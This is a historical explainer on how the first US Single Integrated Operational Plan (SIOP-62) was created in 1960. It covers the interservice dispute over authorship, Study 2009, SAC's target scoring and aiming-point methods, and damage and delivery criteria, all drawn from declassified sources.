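# Computers and the first US nuclear war plan: how SIOP-62 was made and why officials could not bend it

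## Why the United States made a single nuclear war plan in 1960

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, was the first American war plan to combine the long-range nuclear forces of all the armed services in one attack. A staff at Offutt Air Force Base, outside Omaha, Nebraska, wrote it in about four months of 1960, and it took effect the following spring. It targeted the Soviet Union, China and their allies, which American planners together called the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". The plan covered only the opening attack of a general nuclear war. The president could order that attack in reply to a Soviet strike, or preemptively if warned that the Soviet Union was about to attack.

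The United States had had atomic war plans since the 1940s. By the late 1950s it had several at once, written by different commanders for different forces, and in places they conflicted. Nearly everyone involved wanted to fix this, but they disagreed bitterly about who should write the single plan that would replace the others. President Dwight Eisenhower settled the dispute in August 1960, and the way he settled it did much to determine what kind of plan he got.

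### Who held the weapons and who gave the orders

Under the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, the president gave orders to the secretary of defense, who passed them through the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the military services and their chairman) to the commanders in the field. The act also required the chairman to inform the secretary whenever the Joint Chiefs could not agree. Thomas Gates, who became secretary in December 1959, announced that he would meet with them in person about such disagreements and go to the president if necessary. He had to take the disagreement over nuclear targeting to the president.

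The Strategic Air Command (SAC), an Air Force command headquartered at Offutt and led by General Thomas Power, held most of the US long-range nuclear weapons. At the end of the 1950s it had 260,000 men and thousands of aircraft, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). SAC aimed to keep about a third of its bombers fuelled and armed, with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes, because a Soviet missile attack would give only minutes of warning. Its first Atlas intercontinental missiles entered service in September 1959.

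By the late 1950s, though, SAC was no longer the only command with nuclear-armed aircraft. The regional commands, for Europe, the Atlantic, the Pacific and other areas, had their own, on land and on the Navy's carriers. These were called unified commands because each put units from several services under one officer, while SAC, which belonged to a single service, was a specified command. Even a fighter-bomber could now carry a one-megaton weapon, with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President John F. Kennedy, includes a March 1960 count of all the targets that commanders had firmly scheduled for attack. SAC's forces would strike about half of them and the other commanders' forces the rest.

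### Duplicated targets and failed conferences

Many targets mattered to more than one commander. A Soviet bomber base within reach of Western Europe, for example, threatened the forces of the American commander there and was also the kind of target SAC was meant to destroy, so both might send a weapon to it. If the first weapon worked, the second would be wasted, and a crew that arrived around the time of another nuclear explosion might well be killed. Planners called these clashes time-over-target conflicts.

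The Joint Chiefs had been trying since 1952 to eliminate overlaps and conflicts between the commands' strike plans. They set up two Joint Coordination Centers, one in England and one in Hawaii, where the commands could coordinate their strikes during a war. In 1954 they asked each commander for a target list to compare with the others before any war began. SAC hosted a conference the next year to work out how to do this, but the officers agreed only to meet again, which they did every year through 1958. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the 1957 and 1958 meetings did not significantly reduce the number of targets that two or even three commands planned to hit, and each exercise of the system from 1958 to 1960 revealed more than 200 time-over-target conflicts.

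Part of the reason was that the commanders exchanged lists of targets that interested them, without considering whether they intended to strike each target or could reach it in time. Most of them also did not know how many weapons they would have. SAC had complete weapons at its disposal, but the other commanders planned with "allocated" ones, a share of the stockpile that the Joint Chiefs assigned to them on paper without giving them the right to possess it. These commanders could not say which of their strikes would happen.

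The coordination centers depended on radio and teletype, and messages piled up even in peacetime exercises. The Navy also complained that having to keep reporting by radio gave away a ship's position. Both the Navy and the Air Force disliked the system, but each blocked the other's remedy. Gates told Eisenhower that the commanders also coordinated "without benefit of referee", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, which preserves notes taken by the president's son John. Gates added that some of the Navy's weapons would not arrive until about fifteen days into the war.

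### Twining's memorandum of August 1959

General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former head of the Air Force, gave up on coordination in the summer of 1959. On 17 August he wrote to Neil McElroy, Gates's predecessor, that the existing arrangements could not produce much more progress. He asked for a national strategic target list of what the United States would attack, and a "single integrated operational plan" for attacking it. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified papers on the plan, quotes the principle behind both requests, that atomic operations should be "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible" and rely as little as possible on communications after H-hour, when operations begin.

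"Automatic" meant that commanders would carry out orders written in peacetime, without needing to consult one another once the war had started. It did not mean that machines would launch weapons. Planners would now settle months ahead what the coordination centers had tried to settle by radio in the first hours. This made sense given 200 conflicts per exercise and communications that nobody trusted under attack. But a plan that needed no messages after H-hour was hard to change by message once it was under way. Much of the rigidity that later officials complained about began with this approach, a year before the planning staff existed.

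Twining wanted the attack to be large as well as prearranged. He put Soviet long-range nuclear forces first on the target list, followed by government and military control centers, war industry, and population centers. He thought prevailing in a general war was so important that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side", by which he meant more force. He wanted SAC's commander to write the plan, since SAC operated most of the forces, and he wanted the Navy's carriers to have no prearranged strategic targets.

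A week later he sent the Joint Chiefs 18 questions on targeting, including which agency should write an integrated plan and whether carriers should have targets at H-hour. The Air Force backed him. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps saw a single plan as the first step towards a single command over their weapons and wanted the Joint Chiefs to do the targeting themselves. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, replied that he would reluctantly accept a single plan if the Joint Chiefs had the final say and every command concerned took part. But he thought a "single pre-conceived plan" would lose the flexibility of letting several commanders run their own strikes, and he wanted somebody to work out "how much is enough" before anyone set the size of the attack.

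The answers were so far apart that nothing happened for the rest of the year.

### Study 2009 and the "optimum mix"

While the chiefs argued over who should aim the weapons, another group was studying which targets to hit. Its work stemmed from a November 1958 briefing to Eisenhower by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a body under the National Security Council that estimated how a nuclear war would turn out. In the subcommittee's scenario, the United States responded to a surprise attack by, among other things, striking every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people with one weapon each. The prospect evidently appalled Eisenhower. He said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and he wanted to know which targets "would most economically paralyze the Soviet nation".

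The study he then ordered took its name, Study 2009, from the number of the council's action. Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey directed it. His staff looked ahead to 1963 and compared three sets of targets by their value for deterrence:

- mainly military targets
- mainly cities and industry
- an "optimum mix" of the two

They also had to find the smallest number of targets the United States must be able to destroy to prevail in a general war, and the forces needed to destroy them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's summary for Kennedy said that the military and urban lists each had shortcomings, but that a mix of the two had no major limitation and a successful attack on it should let the United States prevail. The forces already due for 1963 could deliver the necessary weapons to each target with 75 to 90 percent assurance.

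Burr, writing in 2004, knew of no surviving copy of the study, so the meaning of "prevail" in its conclusion has to come from people who read it. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his diary that it meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese, and in effect destroying about 100 cities. Eisenhower had begun by asking for economy. He got the minimum force needed to win a nuclear war, which is larger than the force needed to deter one.

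A restricted meeting of the National Security Council took up the study on 12 February 1960. Nobody kept minutes, and Kistiakowsky's diary is the only known account. Kistiakowsky privately found the amount of destruction "appalling", Burke objected to overkill "fairly strongly", and Eisenhower was also greatly concerned about it. Eisenhower then approved Twining's recommendation. The optimum mix became the basis for planning, with at least a 75 percent chance for each target that a weapon would reach the point where its carrier releases it. Planners called this chance the assurance of delivery.

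That approval remained in effect despite Eisenhower's doubts. In September 1961, when the Joint Chiefs explained to Kennedy why the plan worked best as a whole, they first cited the presidential decision that the attack must include both military and urban-industrial targets.

### The dispute over who should write the plan

The Navy's new missile submarine, Polaris, was due in service in late 1960 and had turned an old irritation into a serious dispute. The Air Force wanted a unified strategic command to control the submarines as well as SAC's bombers and missiles. Burke answered that Polaris could not work apart from the rest of the fleet, which it needed for communications and safe coordination with other ships, and that it belonged under the regional commanders with large naval forces. The Army and the Marine Corps supported him.

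In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls advising his superiors, as a colonel on the Air Staff, that a single plan did not require a single commander. If they dropped the claim to Polaris and asked for a joint planning group at Omaha under SAC's commander, they could still get a single plan. His memoir gets some of the chronology wrong (it dates Burke's appeal to Eisenhower to December 1960, four months late), but documents from the time confirm that the Air Force changed course. On 10 June 1960 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief, conceded to Gates that a unified command was unlikely to win support. As a "lesser solution", he proposed naming SAC's commander the "Strategic Targeting Authority", with power over targets, the timing of strikes and the use of forces.

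By July the Air Force wanted that officer to write both the target list and the plan, under a policy set by the Joint Chiefs. The Navy and the Marine Corps wanted the Joint Chiefs to be responsible for both documents and to work out the attacks with the field commanders. The Marines had warned a year earlier that giving the targeting to one commander would create a "monolithic" structure, liable to fail if its communications failed. The Army's position was closer to the Air Force's. It would let SAC's commander do the work as an agent of the Joint Chiefs, but with less authority than White wanted.

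The services also disagreed about the plan's purpose. The Air Force aimed to destroy the enemy's "will and ability to wage war" and wanted targets ranked, apparently with nuclear forces at the top. The Army and Navy would settle for destroying or neutralising key groups of targets, and they objected to the ranking. Both wanted limits on weapons that burst at ground level, which produce the most fallout, because the wind could carry it onto American troops and friendly countries. The Air Force saw no need for further limits. Everyone in the discussions knew that whoever wrote the plan would partly determine what it contained.

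The Air Force also made a practical argument. In a paper of 29 June 1960 that sets out the rival positions, it held that whoever kept the target list "must have immediately available electronic computing machines of considerable capacity". This favored SAC in Omaha, which claimed a clear lead in computing over the Joint Staff, the officers in Washington who worked for the Joint Chiefs. Gates seems to have accepted the point. He told Eisenhower that SAC had a highly integrated system for targeting and the resources to spend on "elaborate computers", and Burr concludes that the computers were apparently a significant reason for his choice. Burr's caution is justified, because Gates's written proposal said only that the Joint Staff was "not organized, manned or equipped" for the job, which may include computers but does not mention them. The computers may not have deserved the credit, since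 a Navy inquiry that October put their share of SAC's targeting work below 5 percent.

Gates had by then met the Joint Chiefs fifteen times on the subject. He wanted one plan, which he thought only SAC could produce, but he opposed a unified strategic command because the problems of SAC and of Polaris were too different. He told Eisenhower that nuclear retaliation was the work of "a single mission force, inflexible in nature", and therefore a specialised job that the Joint Chiefs could safely hand to an agent. Eisenhower first thought of giving the Chiefs six months to write a plan themselves and replacing them all if they failed. He came to accept using SAC, more readily once Gates had promised to add planners from the other services.

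### Burke's appeal to Eisenhower

On 10 August 1960, Gates sent the draft orders to Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, and warned him that Burke was coming to protest (*Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*). The meeting the next morning lasted two hours. In his own record of it, the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, Burke complains of having to claw his way "up the cliff over and over again".

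Eisenhower thought the dispute was about procedure. He said everyone agreed that there should be one plan, and Burke only disagreed about who should write it. Burke said that was not quite right, because SAC would produce a completely different target list and plan from the Joint Staff's. He argued that the Joint Chiefs could influence the work while their own staff was doing it, but not while another agency was. He also said that one commander should not write every detail of routes and timing into a "fixed rigid plan" for another commander's forces.

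Eisenhower replied that it made no difference to him who did the work, because the Joint Chiefs would be able to check it. Burke objected that if their organisation could not make the plan, it would have great trouble checking it, especially in a hurry. This argument has held up better than anything else he said that morning, and it does not depend on sharing his suspicion that the Air Force was trying to take over every nuclear weapon in the country. The case for SAC was that nobody else had the people and equipment for the job, yet the safeguard relied on somebody else to review the result.

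Tempers rose. Twining said the Navy would wreck the scheme unless the president made an irrevocable decision on the spot, and Eisenhower gently rebuked him. But the president agreed with Gates on the substance. According to Burr, who drew on the White House record, Eisenhower demanded a fully integrated plan in which all the forces struck their first blow at the same time and every attack was "firmly laid on". He meant this only for the first day, after which the regional commanders could use their forces as they saw fit under the Joint Chiefs. Although the plan later frightened him, he had asked for the firmness himself.

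Burke left believing that the president would make a final decision only after Power had drawn up a target list and a plan and everyone had had the chance to analyse them. Instead, the trial arrangement became permanent. Four days later Burke himself spoke of it as settled, in a talk with Gates recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He said that he did not agree "one damned bit", but that the Navy would support it. He asked that the Joint Chiefs have access to all the data, raw and finished. Otherwise he expected "a snow job", and he worried that a plan nobody could examine might end up setting the number of weapons and the defense budget. Gates agreed. He wanted to move quickly because he feared that the next administration, whichever party won in November, would put the Navy's missiles under an Air Force commander. He thought that his scheme would prevent this and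 would also let the Joint Chiefs "get hold of SAC".

### The planning staff at Omaha

Gates issued his decision on 16 August. Power kept his command of SAC and also became Director of Strategic Target Planning, a post in which he acted as the agent of the Joint Chiefs. He had four months to form a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at SAC headquarters and submit the target list and the plan, which were due on 14 December. His deputy had to come from another service, and Gates chose Rear Admiral Edward Parker, an expert on nuclear weapons.

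The Joint Chiefs kept the right to set policy, approve both documents and fix the date on which the plan took effect. They placed a permanent liaison group at Omaha to watch the work. The regional commanders had to send senior representatives, commit forces to the plan, and schedule no attack of their own on any listed target. Power, who headed the largest force, had no authority to command theirs. The conferences had had no one to settle disagreements, but under Gates's draft, Power would settle any he had with a commander about tactics or the use of forces so that the plan could go forward, and then report the disagreement to the Joint Chiefs.

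The Joint Chiefs' guidance to the new staff, the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy, appeared the same month. It set levels of damage and the 75 percent assurance of delivery, and it called for attacks on a "minimum list" of targets. Gates's draft had required planners to destroy urban-industrial centers as far as necessary to paralyze the enemy's economy, but the final text required them to reach the general level of destruction in Study 2009. A planner working from the draft would have had to judge when an economy stops functioning, and might have stopped before reaching that level.

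The staff was formally joint, but most of its members came from the Air Force. Blackburn (1960), in *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, counted 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marine Corps. Every division chief was an Air Force officer, and any division with a Navy deputy also had a more senior Air Force deputy. The SAC members, like Power, held posts in both organisations and could reach him through either. Blackburn was a Navy admiral collecting reasons for the Army to join the Navy's side, and he admitted that he was working from incomplete papers, but other evidence fits his account. The first staffing table, which Wainstein and colleagues reproduce, listed 269 posts, including enlisted men and civilians, with 219 to be filled from SAC. Blackburn reported that the rationale was for each service to have planners roughly in proportion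 to the forces it would send.

### The finished plan

The staff finished the plan ahead of its deadline, and the Joint Chiefs and Gates approved it on 2 December 1960 after a review at Omaha. Sources differ on when it took effect. Some accounts give 1 July 1961, the first day of fiscal year 1962, but this cannot be right because a cable from Omaha on 28 April describes the planning staff updating a plan already in force. The Joint Chiefs' decision of 9 December 1960 set the date at 1 April 1961, and it is a better authority than their briefing for Kennedy five months after the plan took effect, which gives 15 April.

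The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in September 1961 that the planners had started from more than 80,000 potential targets and kept 3,729 installations. Many of these were close enough together for one weapon to damage several, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. SAC's history of the plan, which *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) helped bring to light, gives a slightly lower figure of 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The forces would take off from 112 bases.

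With about 15 minutes of warning, the president could launch the alert force, the bombers and missiles kept ready to go, which had 1,004 delivery vehicles carrying 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more to prepare, he could also send the follow-on force, for a total of 2,244 vehicles and 3,267 weapons. There were 12 options in between. The 14 options differed in how many bombers and missiles had time to get ready, and none was a plan for a smaller war with a more limited aim.

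## How targets were listed, scored and grouped

The planners at Omaha could draw on files the Air Force had compiled for more than a decade on places it might bomb, and on SAC's own methods for deciding which of them mattered most. They had to choose the installations to attack, compare the value of a bomber base with that of a steelworks, and decide where to aim so that one explosion would damage as much as possible. Machines helped with parts of this work, but much of it required human judgment.

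### The Air Force's target files

The longest catalogue was the Bombing Encyclopedia, which listed every target the Air Force had identified. It grew from about 2,000 entries in 1946 to more than 78,000 by the late 1950s, when Clinard described it in *Developments in Air Targeting*, a secret article for other intelligence officers. He linked this growth to increasingly destructive weapons, writing that they required the Air Force to target areas and installations it had previously left out.

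The Air Force kept a shorter list, the Target Data Inventory, for war planning. It contained more than 9,000 installations and about 4,500 "populated places". Early in 1957 the Joint Chiefs made it the basis for the nuclear sections of the commands' war plans. The codes and reference numbers in all the Air Force's target publications now had to agree, so its Directorate of Targets designed a standard form and set out to complete one for every entry in the Bombing Encyclopedia.

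The form had five parts. The first held codes for sorting by hand or machine, and the second identified and located the target. The third gave its category and characteristics, the fourth listed maps and photographs, and the fifth named the sources. For a factory, an analyst would enter details such as the site's elevation, the roof area in thousands of square feet and the output in thousands of pounds. Other boxes showed which American commands had nominated the target and what information was still missing, such as the size of its workforce. The directorate also kept the data on magnetic tape, from which a computer could print lists such as all the airfields within range of a given type of aircraft.

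Analysts also estimated a country's total output in each industry, including the output of plants they had not found. They could then calculate each known plant's share of the total and rank the plants within an industry. But the rankings did not extend across categories, and the form had no measure of how many engine factories were worth one bomber base.

Clinard acknowledged that the directorate had no central library, so an analyst could never be sure he had seen every document about his target. He also worried that people who spent their days translating reports into codes would lose "the feel for the intelligence" on which their judgments depended.

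The planning staff chose its 3,729 installations from this mass of entries. The Navy was suspicious of the intelligence behind the choices. On 1 November 1960 Blackburn wrote that he suspected SAC of manipulating intelligence to serve its own policy. He was trying to document this, but apparently did not succeed. A month later his superior, Burke, told the Navy's senior officers in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that the basic intelligence was jointly agreed. He said SAC had developed the operational intelligence by itself for lack of time, but the Navy had found no significant errors in it. Burke added that there had been very little time to look, so the Navy's review could have ruled out only an obvious fraud.

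### Alfa, bravo and omega points

SAC ranked targets by giving them points. According to Burke, the kind of installation determined the kind of points. Military installations and the centers from which military and government leaders exercised control earned "alfa" points, and urban and industrial targets earned "bravo" points. (The names are a trap for anyone reading further, because planners reused them. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, uses "Bravo" for military targets other than nuclear forces.)

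Eisenhower had approved the "optimum mix" of Study 2009, so the planning staff had to rank airfields and steelworks on a single list, even though the two kinds of target were scored on separate scales. Burke reported that the planners found the two kinds of points "not mathematically compatible" and had to invent a third, omega points, to combine them. He described omega points as an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity". Burke was not a neutral witness, but SAC was already working on a replacement for the system, and the Navy had begun designing its own at its research center, the David Taylor Model Basin.

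No calculation could have solved the problem. A factory can be scored by its share of national production and a bomber base by the threat from its aircraft, but to add the two scores, somebody has to decide how much lost production is worth as much as a destroyed bomber. That decision depends on the purpose of the war. An attack meant to limit damage to the United States would put nearly all the value on the bombers, at least while they were still on the ground, while one meant to punish would put much more on the factories. The omega points depended on such a judgment, but it was hard to see because they were single numbers.

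The Army made a similar complaint in a position paper of mid-November 1960, which Burr summarises. It called the point values "arbitrary" and the attacks on urban-industrial areas "indiscriminate" and "wasteful", and thought the plan overemphasised "non-productive military targets". In early 1961, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the Navy asked for values that reflected the needs of all the commands, not just SAC's. That April the Joint Chiefs told the planning staff to study how to improve the system.

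### Target islands and aiming points

The planners gave points to individual installations, but grouped those that could share a weapon into a "target island", a term Burr found in SAC's history of the plan. An island might include an air base, a headquarters and several factories. The planners chose a "desired ground zero", or aiming point, somewhere on the island. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, a report on his visit to Omaha in November 1960, Kistiakowsky explained that the staff chose aiming points to maximize damage to the whole complex of targets, using what he called "quasi-objective machine operations".

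An invented example shows how the choice works. An airfield, an engine factory and a rail yard lie along a straight road. The factory is 4 miles and the rail yard 7 miles east of the airfield. The airfield is worth 50 points, and the factory and the rail yard 30 each. One weapon destroys everything within 3 miles of its aiming point and nothing beyond. Where should planners aim it?

| Aiming point | Installations destroyed | Points | Points if urban-industrial values double |
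|---|---|---|---|
| On the airfield | Airfield | 50 | 50 |
| 2 miles east | Airfield and factory | 80 | 110 |
| 5 miles east | Factory and rail yard | 60 | 120 |

The best aiming point for a single weapon is 2 miles east of the airfield, halfway to the factory. That point might be a field or a housing estate, because the method gives no weight to what lies between the targets. One weapon of this size cannot destroy all three targets, because the airfield and the rail yard are 7 miles apart and it covers only 6 miles from end to end. A larger weapon with a radius of 4 miles would destroy all three from a point 3.5 miles east of the airfield, for 110 points. In real calculations, the chance of damage falls off gradually with distance. The Air Force had a slide calculator that estimated this chance from the weapon's size, the height of the burst and the distance from the aiming point.

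The last column of the table shows how the best aiming point depended on the way planners merged the two scales. If they count urban and industrial points double, the aiming point moves 3 miles and the airfield survives, even though the map and the weapon are the same. In this example, any multiplier above five-thirds has the same effect.

But this matters only when weapons are scarce. A planner with two weapons can put one near the airfield and the other near the rail yard and destroy both, whatever their scores. The planning staff was much closer to this situation than to scarcity. Because so many steps relied on judgment, Kistiakowsky thought the point system was of "very secondary importance". He also wrote that its faults had no grave consequences as long as the plan assumed that the whole alert force would be used, because there were so many weapons. He was more worried about later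 plans for whatever forces survived a surprise attack. In those plans, the order of the targets would determine which ones to leave alone, and a bad scoring system could waste weapons or produce false "evidence" that the United States needed more.

### The three parts of the target list

The final list combined targets that were there for different reasons. SAC's history, as Burr summarises it, divides them into three groups:

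- the minimum list of installations that the staff thought it had to destroy to meet the Joint Chiefs' targeting policy
- air defenses that stood between the attacking forces and those installations
- "other targets" of value and opportunity

Burke gave almost the same description in December 1960, but he separated out targets that the regional commanders had to destroy to protect their own forces. Only the first group followed directly from the policy. Attacking it required destroying the second group, because fighters and anti-aircraft missiles could shoot down bombers on their way to a headquarters deep inside the Soviet Union. The third group had much looser limits, because almost any military base or factory has some value.

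The minimum list contained nuclear delivery forces, government and military headquarters, and urban-industrial targets. In 1960 it largely lacked one important kind of target, Soviet intercontinental missile sites, because American intelligence did not yet know where they were. The planners did target bomber bases, whether the United States or the Soviet Union struck first. Blouin and Ingelido's *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* circulated the ground rules that the planning staff's policy committee had approved on 14 September 1960. One rule called for a common target system, made up of targets that would be of primary importance whichever side struck first. The Army objected that in retaliation this could mean bombing airfields that the bombers had already left.

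The best breakdown of the installations is in a June 1961 Joint Chiefs report on the Berlin crisis, which Unredacted describes. It listed 983 installations as nuclear threats, a broad category that included reserve airfields and air depots as well as bomber bases, missiles and nuclear storage sites. The planners left 230 of the airfields for the full force to attack. The report also listed 103 government control centers in the Soviet Union and China, plus 23 others that shared a location with another target. The alert force would attack 199 cities and the full force 295.

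The figures for cities are hard to reconcile with what the planning staff told Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, in February 1961. It said the list had 151 urban-industrial targets, of which the alert force would strike 130. Most likely, the Joint Chiefs counted cities and the planning staff counted aiming points. A city might be hit by a weapon that the planners had classed as military because it was aimed at a headquarters or bomber base there. If this explanation is right, the plan would have struck far more cities than it had urban-industrial aiming points.

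### Why the counts differ

Writers on SIOP-62 give several totals for its targets, often without saying what they are counting. The first source of confusion is the difference between an installation and an aiming point. The historian David Rosenberg, whom Burr cites, found that the aiming points covered some 2,600 separate installations from a database of 4,100. The Joint Chiefs' briefing in September 1961 gave 3,729 installations for the same number of aiming points. Rosenberg and the Joint Chiefs may have used different editions of the list or different rules for counting separate installations.

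The totals for aiming points are more consistent than they look:

| Date | Aiming points | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1960 | 654 | The alert force, in a progress report from Omaha |
| 22 November 1960 | 750 | The minimum list, in a cable from Burke |
| Late 1960 | 1,043 | The whole first plan, in SAC's history |
| 28 April 1961 | 725 | The alert force, in a cable from Omaha |
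| 28 April 1961 | 1,060 | All the committed forces, in the same cable |
| 13 September 1961 | 1,060 | The whole list, in the briefing for Kennedy |

The 750 targets are part of the 1,043, which also includes air defenses and other targets of value. Of the 1,043 aiming points, 706 were in the Soviet Union and 337 were in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. Officials have kept secret how the 337 were divided among those countries. The 725 targets are also part of the 1,043 and include 41 air defense targets, 20 of which protected Soviet strategic nuclear forces.

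The increase from 1,043 to 1,060 looks like ordinary revision, as new weapons arrived and SAC prepared to keep half of its bombers on ground alert instead of a third. A total of 1,077, sometimes quoted for later in 1961, would fit the same pattern. In 2007 Burr gave a figure of about 1,700 aiming points for the fall of 1960, but the fuller text of SAC's history that came out two years later contradicts it. The figure may come from confusion with the 1,706 weapons that the alert force was to use.

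### What SAC's 1956 study passed on

Much of this was older than the planning staff. Kistiakowsky thought that in its choice of targets the new plan was a refinement and expansion of SAC's earlier plans "rather than a brand new approach". A SAC target list from four years earlier supports his view. In 1956 the Joint Chiefs asked the commands how many nuclear weapons they would need in 1959, and SAC answered that June with more than 800 pages of targets. In 2015 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published most of the declassified text.

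Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) set two tasks. SAC would first win the "Air Power Battle" by destroying the Soviet bloc's air forces, then carry out the "systematic destruction" of whatever else supported the bloc's war effort. SAC defined air power broadly enough to include nuclear stockpiles, aircraft factories, fuel storage, and government and military control centers, so Moscow contained many air power targets.

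The study listed more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities, each with a priority number that, along with some operational considerations, determined the type of weapon. Each airfield was usually a single aiming point, while cities were divided into many more targets. The National Security Archive counted 179 entries for Moscow and 145 for Leningrad, including factories, rail yards and power stations. It noted that SAC may not have meant to drop a bomb on each of them, since it could have grouped neighbouring installations into target islands. Every city in the two lists also had a target labelled "population", which the study did not explain.

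The planners of 1960 still gave nuclear air forces high priority and treated control centers as military targets, but they changed the order of attack. In 1956 the bloc's basic industries were to be attacked only after the air battle was over, while the optimum mix put military and urban-industrial targets into the same opening attack. The list also became much shorter. In 1956 SAC had asked for weapons to cover 3,400 aiming points, but 1,055 of these were projections, places that it expected intelligence to find or locate more precisely by 1959.

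SAC also had to show what it could do with a limited supply of nuclear material, equivalent to 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its planners calculated that with this supply they could be sure of destroying only 1,209 aiming points, so they produced a second list of that length. In 1956, at least, a limit on material could shorten SAC's target list by almost two-thirds, even though the enemy and the purpose of the war stayed the same.

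### The "capabilities plan" criticism

The Navy and the Army thought that the same thing had happened in 1960, though this time there were enough weapons to make the list longer. Planners can start with an objective, work out which targets must be destroyed to achieve it, and then assign the forces needed, or they can start with the forces on hand and find the best use for all of them. Blackburn wrote in his memorandum of 1 November that SIOP-62 was the second kind of plan, an "open ended capabilities plan". The Joint Chiefs had asked for a minimum list of targets that would accomplish an "essential national task", and he thought nobody had drawn one up.

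General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, made the same point to the Joint Chiefs in January 1961. He thought that more precise objectives would let the United States neutralise the bloc's ability to make war with the same effort or less. Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting head of the Atlantic Command, added that the full force would cause more destruction than the targeting policy called for. He wanted the Joint Chiefs to define the essential task first. Burke told his officers that the list was "probably bigger than necessary". As in August, he feared that the plan would determine how many weapons the country bought. More weapons could then justify a longer list, which could in turn justify more weapons.

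The planning staff's rules support much of this. The policy committee had decided in September that every force available at any time in 1961 would have a part in the plan. The follow-on forces would improve the odds against targets that the alert force was already attacking and "expand the target coverage to lesser priority targets". The number of bombers and missiles was therefore an input to the plan, and the list included lesser targets partly because there were weapons left to hit them. If Burke's 750 and SAC's 1,043 are both right, nearly 300 aiming points, or more than a quarter of the total, were outside the minimum list. Some of these were air defenses that the bombers had to get past, but in April 1961 the alert force's list had only 41 air defense targets.

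The criticism is weaker for the minimum list. The staff did derive that list from a policy, and Kistiakowsky, who had little reason to flatter the staff, reported that it was following its directives. Burke believed from naval intelligence estimates that even 750 aiming points were too many. But the policy's standard was the destruction in Study 2009, and a staff that had to meet it could reasonably arrive at a long list, so the policy was at least as much at fault as the staff.

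That was roughly the planners' answer. In their ground rules, they also promised to use only as many weapons as each target required, and the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the effort against each target was in proportion to its worth. General Power told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan too, and he repeated this in June and July. Burke himself conceded that using all the committed forces was "entirely within the ground rules". This justifies the staff's conduct, but it does not answer Decker's question of whether a smaller attack would have achieved the same thing, which the staff had no reason to ask because they had orders to find a use for every weapon.

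The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands at Omaha kept making this complaint through 1961. The Pacific Command's officer warned that if planners used the old methods for the next plan, they would again find a use for every weapon they were given and put them all into the largest possible first attack. When the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance that October, they explicitly asked for a capabilities plan, but they used the term in a narrower sense, to mean that the staff should count only the forces that existed when the plan took effect.

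## How damage requirements set the number of weapons

The planning staff's orders to find a use for every weapon did not specify how many should go to each aiming point. The goal was for at least one weapon to reach each point. Because bombers might crash or be shot down by Soviet fighters, and missiles might fail on their launchers, planners often assigned two, three or four weapons to a point. The number depended on the required probability of damage and the required probability that a weapon would arrive. Raising either requirement by a few percentage points could add hundreds of weapons to the attack.

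### The damage criteria and the assurance of delivery

Censors blacked out parts of the damage criteria in the Joint Staff's draft of the targeting policy, dated April 1960. Burr reconstructed them in 2004. He had the percentages but had to infer which targets each one applied to, and he assumed that they followed the order of the target priorities on the page before. On that reading, the draft called for:

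- a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear forces and nuclear storage sites
- a 90 percent chance of moderate damage to military and government control centers
- a 90 percent chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in urban-industrial targets

In American military usage, severe damage puts an installation permanently out of use, and moderate damage puts it out of use until it has major repairs. Burr thought his matching only "very possibly" right, but the guidance for the next plan supports the first line. That guidance, issued in October 1961, called for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and nuclear storage.

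The minimum assurance of delivery is documented at 75 percent, and the planning staff went well above it. SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent, according to Strategic Air Command's history of the next plan. In a cable of November 1960, Admiral Burke complained that 97 percent was required for 202 aiming points, most of them presumably nuclear targets. The planners later cut this group to 7 but required 95 percent for another 215, according to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, which Burr cites. The Joint Chiefs' Berlin report of June 1961, which Unredacted describes, also gave 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the continental United States. The reason for such a high figure is obvious, since bombers from a surviving base could destroy an American city.

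But the nuclear targets account for only part of the excess. If 202 of the 1,043 aiming points were at 97 percent, and all points counted equally in the average, the other 841 must have averaged about 82 percent to bring the whole list to 85.

The probabilities of delivery and damage also had to be multiplied together. Suppose a weapon has a 90 percent chance of doing the required damage if it arrives. With a 75 percent chance of arriving, its overall chance of doing that damage is only 67.5 percent; with a 97 percent chance of arriving, it is about 87 percent. To get close to 90 percent overall, a planner therefore had to raise the assurance of delivery far above the minimum. Blackburn complained about this in his memorandum of 1 November 1960. He thought the damage criteria were already extremely high, and wrote that the staff's interpretation of the guidance on delivery had "compounded"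 them.

### Why the last few percent cost so much

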